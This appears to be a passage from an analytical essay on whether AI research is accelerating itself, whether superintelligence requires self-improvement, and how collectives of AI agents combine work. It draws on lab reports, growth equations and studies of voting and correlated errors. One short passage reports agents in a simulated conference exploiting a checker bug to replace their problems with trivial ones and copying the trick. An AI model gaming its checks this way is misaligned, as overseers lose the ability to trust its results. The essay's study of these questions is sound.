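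The formula assumes that tasks are done one after another and the amount of work stays the same, but people often do more of a task when it takes less effort. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a human four years. The company gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the four years should not be counted as time saved on research. Speeding up one task can also cause delays in another. Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

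### What the laboratories report

Most figures come from AI companies themselves, and few measure the pace of research directly. Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

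Even if AI writes a high share of the code, that does not show a recursive loop. Compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a chip, have produced most machine code for decades, and some even compile their own next versions. Nobody expects this to cause an intelligence explosion, because people still decide what the next compiler should do. Writing code is also only part of AI research. If coding took 30 per cent of research time and became eight times faster, research as a whole would be about 1.36 times faster. For a recursive loop, the code would also have to make the next model better at research, and that model would have to make the following gain easier or quicker.

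Staff surveys come closer to measuring productivity, but they rely on guesswork. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would with no AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found smaller gains of 1.4 to 2 times in its own survey of technical workers, according to Cunningham and colleagues. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, warns that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

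Choosing what to work on is one of the parts of research that AI has sped up least. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with what the researcher did. It preferred the suggestions of the best model of November 2025 51 per cent of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

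In September 2026, Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, with Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports these results for August:

- Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At this level, AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises.
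- More than 90 per cent of the work is at AL3 or above. At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction.
- None of the work measured is at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. It measures who does the work, but a task that Claude leads could still take as long as before. If the percentages matched shares of working time before AI, the formula could roughly estimate the possible gain. If the 26 per cent became five times faster, another 64 per cent became one and a half times faster and the last 10 per cent stayed the same, research would move about 1.7 times as fast. These speeds are invented, but they show how AI could be involved in 90 per cent of the work without doubling the pace of research.

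Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference, meaning running models to write code, had grown 100-fold in six months. This is hard to interpret without the starting share, since it could mean growth from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. The increase shows that OpenAI finds the models worth running, but it doesn't measure how much faster the company's research has become.

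The most informative published result is probably in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September. On its internal measures, Anthropic found no lasting doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI. This test covers several of the checks at once, because it requires the acceleration both to last and to be caused by AI. Anthropic also says the model is still far from able to replace its research scientists and engineers. It had judged the earlier Claude Opus 5 to be below its threshold for dramatic acceleration as well.

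A speedup of less than twofold could still be large. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described its research as significantly faster with AI but did not believe it was twice as fast. A laboratory working 1.8 times as fast would do nine years' worth of research in five years.

Some outside evidence comes from METR (2026), which tested Opus 5.5 before its release and examined whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. METR had ten business days of access and received no payment, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary. According to the system card, external testing was consistent with the company's conclusion. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like the automation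 index, which would make future claims easier to trust.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or training compute. They estimate how strong the feedback would have to be to produce it, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

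Their reasoning starts from algorithmic efficiency, a measure of how little compute it takes to train a model to a given level. Efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort has too. This suggests that further gains get harder, and that effort must grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress at the same rate. They also estimate that one more point on the index corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 15 per cent. So a model that is one point better must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent if progress is not to slow down. In their notation the condition is

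$$1 \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1, \quad\text{so}\quad \varepsilon > 0.15$$

The 1 is the return to research effort, 6.5 is the number of index points that a given proportional gain in efficiency adds (on a logarithmic scale), and $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort per index point.

To estimate the actual strength, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. If AI gave engineers no benefit at the start and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff believed, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent, well below the threshold. If engineers actually became only twice as productive, each point raised productivity by about 4 per cent. To average 15 per cent per point, they would have had to become about nine times as productive.

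Even 9 per cent is probably too high as an average, because research also depends on compute for experiments, which does not grow when engineers work faster. But an average over sixteen points would not show a recent change. If productivity rose from twice to four times its original level during the last four points, it rose by about 19 per cent per point over that stretch. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which the feedback can become strong enough for such an acceleration before any acceleration is visible, and in which progress can also be rapid when the feedback is not strong enough.

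The estimate depends on some weak data. The figure for algorithmic efficiency dates from 2024, and nobody outside the AI companies knows how they divide their spending between researchers, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish this breakdown, along with the growth of their algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. The share of advances would be much more useful than the share of code that AI writes.

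They also warn that an acceleration might be narrow. AI systems improve most readily at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making training code run faster. They could keep getting better at optimising AI systems while progressing slowly in fields where a good answer is harder to recognise. Such an acceleration could pass the 15 per cent threshold without producing a system that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

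## Whether AI could become superintelligent without improving itself

Suppose an assessor runs the four checks on the 10,000 frozen copies and finds no self-improvement, yet the collective does superbly on every test she sets. If superintelligence requires self-improvement, the scores must be misleading, and she should look for leaked answers or tasks that are too easy. If there are other routes to superintelligence, the lack of self-improvement gives her no reason to doubt the scores.

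A system may also owe its ability to self-improvement that took place before it existed. A company could let AI systems redesign one another for two years, then freeze the last of them and sell it. That system would never improve itself, even though self-improvement produced it. An assessor therefore can't tell from watching the finished system whether self-improvement was involved, and needs the record of how its makers developed it.

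That record could show no self-improvement, if people did all the research; partial self-improvement, if AI did some of it while people chose the problems and checked the results; or full self-improvement, if AI did all of it and people supplied only money and hardware. An argument that one of these is necessary may not apply to the others.

### Why people might not manage alone

Even if people could not understand a mind far above their own, they might still be able to build one, so that limit is not a good argument that superintelligence requires self-improvement. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could have beaten Kasparov at chess, and natural selection produced human intelligence without any understanding involved. Today's developers design a training process and a way to score the results, rather than each piece of a model's reasoning, and the process produces weights that nobody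 could have written by hand.

The argument is more convincing for scoring. Human developers face the evaluation problem as much as self-improving systems do, because training will reward plans that only sound brilliant if nobody at the company can distinguish them from plans that are. Genewein and colleagues suggest using AI to create tests and help human judges, but then AI would be helping to make better AI. If that were the only remedy, superintelligence would require partial self-improvement.

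People can often check a result they couldn't have produced themselves, for example by running a program, putting a proof through a computer checker, or waiting to see whether patients recover. Some of these checks take years, but an AI doing the research would also have to wait for the results.

Training data may set another limit. Genewein and colleagues describe an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained mainly on human writing can recombine human concepts but not form new ones. They imagine a modern model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the science known before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. If the hypothesis is right, a single model might stall near human level, but AI systems that trained on one another's writing presumably would too. The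 way past the barrier would be to learn from experiments and raw measurements, and human engineers could build a system that does so.

The most serious difficulty is that research gets harder as a field matures. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares it to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. An inflation-adjusted billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip research became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up its pace of improvement only by adding enormous amounts of labour and capital.

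Genewein and colleagues reply that artificial researchers are easy to multiply. At their estimated growth rate for computing, a laboratory could run 18 times as many for the same cost after little more than a year. They admit this is slightly optimistic, because part of the growth comes from spending more on hardware. Without that extra spending, the same increase would take about two years.

This reply works only if AI does the research. The number of human researchers in the world grows by about 4 per cent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). At that rate, an 18-fold increase takes 74 years. One field can grow faster by recruiting from others, as AI has, but it can't do so indefinitely. So even if people were capable of each discovery needed for superintelligence, there might be too few researchers to make them all.

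### What Chalmers and Yudkowsky claim

The two best-known arguments about an intelligence explosion do not say that self-improvement is necessary.

Chalmers calls a method of producing intelligence "extendible" if people can improve it to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning is probably extendible, since developers can add data or computing power, or find a better learning rule. Ordinary human reproduction produces human-level minds but is not extendible, because parents have no way to make it produce more intelligent ones. Chalmers argues that if people create human-level AI by an extendible method, they will soon be able to extend the method and create a system above human level.

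Humans can take this first step without help from AI. In Chalmers's argument, machines take over the design work only afterwards, on the way from somewhat above human level to far above it. He claims that the chain of machines would be enough to get there if nothing interfered, which leaves open whether people could also get there by continuing to extend the method themselves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, also argues that self-improvement would be sufficient for superintelligence. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he says the main issue is the return on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability a system gains when it applies its existing ability to improving minds like its own. High enough returns would produce an intelligence explosion. He treats the size of the returns as an open question and looks for evidence in chess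 programs, computer chips and human evolution.

Human evolution is evidence that superintelligence doesn't require self-improvement. Natural selection turned ape-like ancestors into humans without becoming more intelligent itself. This took millions of years, but it shows that a process can produce something far more intelligent than its starting point without the product helping to improve the process.

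### How far people could get

If people lead the work, they can go beyond human-level AI by scaling up existing methods, inventing new ones, or running more copies of a model that is already as good as a human.

The case for scaling rests on effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were additional hardware. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

- Computing power per dollar grows about 1.5 times.
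- Spending on AI hardware grows about 2.5 times.
- Algorithms become about 3 times as efficient.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Growing tenfold each year for a decade would multiply effective compute by ten billion, enough to run more copies of each of today's AI instances than there are people on Earth.

Spending growth is the least likely of these factors to last, because growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years would multiply spending more than 9,000 times. Genewein and colleagues estimate that even if spending stopped growing tomorrow, the cost of a fixed AI workload would still fall at least fourfold each year. At that rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

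Cheaper computing doesn't guarantee more capable models. To give a sense of the scale, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare OpenAI's GPT-2, which could barely answer a simple question coherently in 2019, with GPT-4, which was a useful assistant in 2023. They estimate that GPT-4 used up to a million times more effective training compute. Writing in 2025, they estimated that developers could increase it another ten-millionfold within a decade, even without a feedback loop from AI research. Part of that increase will already have happened. Nobody knows whether the rest would produce a model far more capable than the best humans, but people could find out without a self-improving system.

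New algorithms are harder to forecast. Human researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and may invent something as important again, but past inventions are little help in predicting when.

More copies are the easiest to quantify. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that running a model of a given ability becomes about 10 times cheaper each year, while the hardware available for running models grows about 2.5 times. If developers used both gains entirely for copies, the AI population would grow about 25 times a year. Starting from 10,000 instances, there would be:

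- 250,000 after one year
- 6.25 million after two years
- about 156 million after three years.

The instances would outnumber the world's roughly ten million human researchers after about 26 months, even if none became more capable than it was at the start. Genewein and colleagues think it is hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to superintelligence, although whether they would depends on how much ability extra copies add.

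A company that never changed its model, however, would get far fewer copies. Much of the tenfold saving comes from replacing a large model with a newer, smaller one that performs equally well. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example compares an OpenAI model from 2022, priced at $20 per million tokens, with a much smaller one from Meta that scores higher and costs about $0.04. A company that kept the original weights would benefit only from hardware growth and from running the same model more efficiently. Hardware growth alone would turn the 10,000 copies into about 156,000 in three years, a thousand times fewer than 156 million. Reaching the larger number would require someone to keep developing new models, but people could do that instead of the AI.

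### A growth model with and without the loop

A simple equation from the economics of innovation shows what self-improvement would add:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,R^{\lambda}A^{\varphi}$$

- $A$ is the capability of AI systems, and $dA/dt$ is how fast it rises.
- $R$ is research input, such as researchers and computers for experiments.
- $c$ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- $\lambda$ measures how well research divides among more workers. At 0.6, doubling the input makes progress only about 52 per cent faster, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
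- $\varphi$ measures how past progress affects new progress. At 0.2, doubling capability makes each year's absolute gain about 15 per cent larger if $R$ stays the same. Since capability itself has doubled, the percentage gain is then much smaller.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives the condition for an intelligence explosion from an equation of this kind, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use one to estimate technological progress.

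Suppose that people do the research and their input grows at a steady rate $n$. The growth rate of capability is $cR^{\lambda}A^{\varphi-1}$. More input pushes it up by $\lambda n$ a year, and growing difficulty pulls it down by $1-\varphi$ times the growth of capability. The two balance when capability grows at

$$\frac{\lambda n}{1-\varphi}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $n$ = 30 per cent, the growth rate is 22.5 per cent a year if $\varphi = 0.2$ and 45 per cent if $\varphi = 0.6$.

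Now suppose that AI does the research. Following Ord, the amount of AI labour is the number of computers multiplied by how efficiently AI uses them. If the number of computers stays fixed, $R$ is proportional to $A$, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{\lambda+\varphi}$$

where $k$ is another constant. If $\lambda+\varphi$ is more than 1, growth speeds up until capability becomes infinite at a definite date. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is less than 1, capability continues to rise, but by a smaller percentage each year. With $\lambda = 0.6$, the sum is 0.8 when $\varphi = 0.2$, so there is no explosion. When $\varphi = 0.6$, the sum is 1.2 and there is one.

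The table shows how long capability takes to increase a thousandfold. All cases in a column start at the same pace, and growth compounds continuously.

| Who does the research | $\varphi = 0.2$ | $\varphi = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| People, with input growing 30 per cent a year | 31 years | 15 years |
| AI, with a fixed number of computers | 66 years | 8 years (infinite after 11) |
| AI, with computers growing 30 per cent a year | 14 years | 5 years (infinite after 6) |

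When progress gets harder quickly, AI on fixed hardware is slower than people whose resources keep growing. When progress gets harder more slowly, AI takes about half as long as people. But in this equation, capability reaches the thousandfold mark in every case and would pass any higher mark, so the self-improvement loop changes only how fast that happens.

Reaching superintelligence through human research alone would still require a very large increase in research input. Input growing by 30 per cent a year would reach 100 times its original level after 15 years and 10,000 times after 31. If it grew by only 4 per cent a year, like the world's supply of researchers, the thousandfold increase would take about 230 years in the first column and 115 in the second. A company might therefore reasonably describe self-improvement as necessary if it means necessary for reaching superintelligence this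 century.

The equation can't settle whether self-improvement is necessary in principle, because it assumes that discoveries get harder for people to make but never run out. Ord points out that diminishing returns alone can't stop progress in models of this form, and that slightly more flexible equations easily produce a plateau. For example, one could multiply the right-hand side by $1 - A/H$, where $H$ is the highest capability that human research can reach. If $H$ were twice the level of a human expert, human research would approach that level but never pass it, however many people worked on the problem.

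Anyone who argues that superintelligence requires self-improvement therefore has to show that $H$ is below superintelligence and that AI researchers would have a higher ceiling. The second point needs its own argument because many of the possible limits would affect AI researchers too. Ord's examples include limits on what silicon chips and neural networks can do and gaps in the available training data. The arguments about design, checking and concepts give reasons to think that $H$ might be low, but none of them provides an estimate.

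### Thorstad's objections to an explosion

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. If he is right, AI probably cannot reach superintelligence by the fastest route.

Thorstad first objects that accelerating growth is an extraordinary claim, and that most growth of this kind flattens out. In 1960, a famous paper extrapolated the history of human population to an infinite number of people by 2026, but the actual figure is about eight billion. Ord replies that probably nobody in the field expects infinite capability. An accelerating curve could describe progress well over a huge range before it stopped fitting, just as an exponential curve describes the early spread of a disease. That supports using such equations, but Thorstad is still entitled to ask for evidence that AI will follow one.

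His second objection is that ideas get harder to find, for AI researchers as much as for human ones. The growth equation already includes this difficulty and still produces an explosion when $\lambda+\varphi$ exceeds 1, so the dispute is about the size of that sum. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, studies of several areas of software suggest that doubling research effort usually more than doubles performance or efficiency. They estimate a roughly even chance that automated AI research would produce accelerating progress.

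Economists have a similar dispute about total economic output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu calculate that AI could cause explosive growth even if returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate diminish markedly. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, objects that their result depends on "a few mammoth assumptions", including that the spread of knowledge can fully offset those diminishing returns.

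Thorstad argues that Chalmers has thin evidence for assuming that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. Chalmers supports this assumption by comparing Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer, with an average person, whose work did not. Thorstad replies that Turing worked at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so his success can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and the ability to design intelligent systems are different.

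The first reply seems right, and it also applies to the software estimates, which cover far fewer doublings than an explosion would need. The second reply weakens the argument less. As *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) explains, Chalmers avoids defining intelligence by arguing that many cognitive capacities correlate with it and that these might explode. He could restate his claim in terms of design ability alone, but he would then need better evidence than the example of Turing.

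Thorstad's third and fourth objections concern bottlenecks and physical limits. A single slow step can hold up the whole process, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Ord's analysis supports these objections. He proves that capability cannot become infinite by a definite date unless the time taken by each pass through the feedback loop, which he calls the generation time, shrinks towards zero.

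Ord illustrates this with a thought experiment by Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI. Computers double in speed after two years, and the AI researchers running on them then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if building and installing a new generation of computers always takes at least three months, growth settles at four doublings a year, a 16-fold increase each year. That is extremely fast, but it is ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity. Ord's examples of real loops range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips.

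Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. Over several decades, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and protein folding. If intelligence had kept pace with hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, which he finds hard to believe. Ord's discussion of measurement weakens the chess example. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so progress that is linear in a program's rating is exponential in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's objection still shows that "a thousand times more capable" means very little without a specified scale. If $A$ measures efficiency, as in the version Ord discusses, a thousandfold rise means that the same computers can do a thousand times as much work of the same quality.

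None of this rules out superintelligence. Thorstad calculates that intelligence doubling every two years would increase a thousandfold in twenty years. He considers that too slow for an intelligence explosion, but the result would still be a superintelligence. He also grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only slightly beyond present knowledge. His objections therefore matter less if superintelligence means outperforming the best human organisations than if it means exceeding humans as far as humans exceed mice.

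Harder ideas and physical limits don't support the claim that superintelligence requires self-improvement either. They slow down human researchers as well as AI ones, and it is much harder to increase the number of human researchers.

### Full, partial and no self-improvement

Superintelligence does not seem to require full self-improvement. Chalmers and Yudkowsky argue only that self-improvement could be enough, and the difficulties with design and checking would at most require AI to help. The fact that people directed every stage of a system's development gives an assessor almost no reason to doubt its high score.

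Partial self-improvement will probably contribute to any superintelligence that companies build, because AI already writes much of their code and they have every reason to use it where human researchers are scarce. But they might be able to build one without it. The contribution also need not compound. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that saved Xerox's engineers some time. This slightly sped up the design of the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost at once. Ord expects a similar limit for a fixed model that repeatedly redesigns the software around it. It might make some gains, but would be very unlikely to take off. Much the same limit applies to the frozen copies and their file store.

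Whether AI could become superintelligent without any self-improvement depends on the kind of superintelligence. A company that already has an expert-level model can create an enormous collective by buying computers to run more copies, without discovering anything more about AI. A single model far beyond the best human is also possible in principle, but much less certain, because people would have to make all the discoveries themselves, and nobody knows whether they could or how many decades they would need.

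A record showing that AI played no part in a system's development should therefore lower the assessor's confidence that the system is superintelligent, but it does not settle the question. Suppose she thinks that one in twenty superintelligences would have such a record, compared with one in five lesser systems. If she started at 50 per cent, the record would bring her down to 20 per cent. If she then ran a well-designed test and got a result a hundred times more likely from a superintelligence than from a lesser system, she would be at about 96 per cent. If the system is claimed to be superintelligent because of the number of its copies, one in twenty is probably too low, and the record should lower her confidence less.

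## What a group of agents can do that its members cannot

Whether 10,000 expert-level copies can do more than a single expert can depends on how the group combines its members' work. It can keep the best of many attempts, take a vote, average estimates or divide a job into parts. These methods suit different tasks, and there may be problems that none of them can solve.

### Many attempts and a reliable checker

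If an agent has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt at a problem has a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one of 500 attempts will succeed about 99.3 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts work well for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to recognise, such as a proof that a computer can check or a program that must pass a set of tests. If nobody can recognise the right answer, the group has to choose one of its 500 answers, and a random choice is right only 1 per cent of the time.

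Language models follow this pattern. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a model on real software faults, using each project's own tests to check the fixes. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt each and 56 per cent with 250. On mathematics problems with no automatic checker, 10,000 attempts per problem produced at least one right answer for 98 per cent of the problems. But when a vote or a scoring model chose the final answer, at most about 41 per cent of the choices were right, hardly more than with 100 attempts. The models in that study are now old, but *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found the same gap with 13 small open models. Using 30 agents instead of one raised the chance that at least one had the right answer by 5 to 20 percentage points, but voting captured almost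 none of that gain.

The 99.3 per cent figure is also a best case. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the true figure is lower whenever the success rate varies between problems. If an agent has a 2 per cent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is still 1 per cent, but 500 attempts solve only about half of the problems.

Perfect checkers are rare too. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. It would accept about five right answers and five wrong ones from the 500 attempts, so the group's final choice would be right about half the time, and making more attempts would not improve this. The checker has to be more reliable when right answers are rarer. If each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, about 99 per cent of the answers this checker accepted would be wrong.

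More attempts also give a group more chances to find a flaw in the checker. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference at which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent discovered a bug that let it replace its problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott.

On a long project, a checker for the finished work may not be enough. Tests can show that a completed program works, but a planner can't use them to choose which of 500 proposed designs to build. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) formalises a version of this problem in which extra samples make a useful step more likely to appear but no easier to recognise.

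### Voting and averaging

A vote needs no checker. Suppose 101 agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. The chance that a majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{101-k}\approx 0.98$$

This is an example of the jury theorem of Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Voting suits questions that have a few possible answers and that the voters get right more often than not. If each agent were right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority would be right about 2 per cent of the time.

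The calculation depends heavily on the agents answering independently. Suppose that in half of all cases every agent repeats one shared answer, which is right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 98 per cent of the independent cases and 60 per cent of the shared ones, or about 79 per cent overall. Adding a million agents would raise this only to 80 per cent.

Copies of one model are especially prone to this. Bay and Yearick show, as do Fortuna and Bertalanič, that as the number of votes grows, the result settles on the model's most common answer. Voting removes the model's occasional slips, but if its most common answer is wrong, more votes make that answer more likely to win. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving the voters different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not solve this problem in competition mathematics.

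Voting also does badly when a question has many right answers, because the right answers split the vote. On a set of causal reasoning problems, *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) found that voting stopped improving after 16 attempts by its fine-tuned models, while choosing answers with a symbolic checker kept improving.

For numerical estimates, a group can take an average. In 1907, Francis Galton reported that the median guess of a crowd at a fair was within 0.8 per cent of an ox's true weight. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared bias $b$ and an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $N$ estimates then has an expected squared error of

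$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

A larger group reduces the independent part of the error but not the shared bias. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. Bias shared by all samples from a model accounted for about 87 per cent of the squared error, so averaging reduced the typical error by only about 6 per cent. Galton's crowd did so well because some people guessed too high and others too low, whereas copies of a model that all guess too high won't correct one another.

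### How often different models make the same mistake

Mixing models should help if they make different mistakes, but measurements from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choices. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If that trend continues, mixing models will help less as models improve.

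The overlap can be even larger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

One way to express such results is to ask how many independent voters a panel is worth. If the errors of any two voters have an average correlation $\rho$, then $N$ voters are worth roughly

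$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than its best member (71.8 per cent). Kohli estimates that nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

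By the same formula, human annotators on this dataset were equivalent to about 5.8 independent votes. The comparison probably favors the humans, because Kohli defined the correct answer as the one most of 100 human annotators chose. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most people read differently.

Mathematics leaves less room for such disputes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including several of the strongest available at the time, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent, so no method that picks one of the models' answers could score above 94.8 per cent. A statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2.3 per cent. The 5.2 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it rests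 on only 17 problems.

Even below such a ceiling, a group needs a way to tell which member to trust. In a smaller test with 15 models, Chen tried several programs meant to pick the best model for each question. They captured little or none of the possible gain, probably because a question's wording is a poor guide to which model will get it right.

Mixing models is most useful when they are about equally good and fail on different questions. Chen found that a more varied group beat a less varied one of the same quality. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that, on Fermi problems, five small models from different families did better together than any of them did alone. But on questions with a single right answer, the mixed groups did not beat their strongest member. An assessor shouldn't treat agreement between several models as though several independent experts had agreed.

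### The Hong-Page theorem

A theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004 seems to offer more support for diverse groups. People often summarise it as "diversity trumps ability".

In their model, agents look for the best solution in a finite set. An agent starts from some solution and moves to a better one if it can find one. When it gets stuck, another agent takes over from the same place. Hong and Page assume that:

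- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent can improve on it
- one agent has the highest average performance.

"Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers" (Hong and Page, 2004) concludes that if the pool of candidates is large enough, a team chosen at random will outperform a team of the same size made up of the best individual performers.

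Suppose there are four possible designs for an engine, worth 10, 20, 30 and 40. Agent A can get from 10 or 20 to 40, but cannot improve on 30. Agent B can get from 30 to 40, but cannot improve on 10 or 20. Starting from a random design, A averages 37.5 and B averages 27.5. Two copies of A still average 37.5, because both get stuck at 30. A and B together always reach 40, so replacing one copy of the better agent with the worse agent improves the team.

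In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found that the theorem's statement needed correcting and argued that the corrected version is trivial. The assumptions guarantee that a team with every kind of agent never gets stuck, while the best agent sometimes does. The theorem compares that team with a group of top performers, who in a large enough pool are all copies of the best agent and therefore get stuck where it does. Thompson also thought the computer simulations published with the theorem showed the well-known usefulness of randomness in search, rather than the value of diversity.

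Her criticism seems right. The theorem doesn't show that ten random applicants will outperform the ten best, because real applicants may all get stuck on the same problem. It also assumes that the agents always know which of two solutions is better. The engine example is still useful for thinking about AI collectives. The 10,000 frozen copies resemble the team of clones, although copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question and so may not all get stuck. A weaker model that gets stuck on different problems might help them more than another thousand copies would.

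### Division of labour and separate context windows

Chen's ceiling applies only to groups that choose one of their members' answers. A group can also build an answer that no member gave, by having different agents do different parts of the work.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, give the example of a group of agents that writes a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the revenue and income figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a fourth assigns the tasks and writes the summary. According to the paper, the group can do financial analysis although none of its members can. But the members lack tools as much as ability. A single capable agent with a search engine, a document reader and a code interpreter might be able to write the whole report.

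Separate context windows are harder for one agent to replace. Suppose a court case involves 5 billion words of documents, and each copy can consider 500,000 words at once. Between them, the 10,000 copies can read all the documents at the same time. A single copy would have to read 10,000 batches in turn and rely on its notes for all but the latest.

The group has to rely on notes too. If the planner can also consider only 500,000 words, each copy can send it just 50. A clerk's name in one batch and a payment in another might together prove a fraud, but neither may seem worth including in a 50-word summary. A shared file store helps if the copies can search it and know what to search for. Dividing a task therefore works best when its parts have few connections, or when the planner knows those connections in advance.

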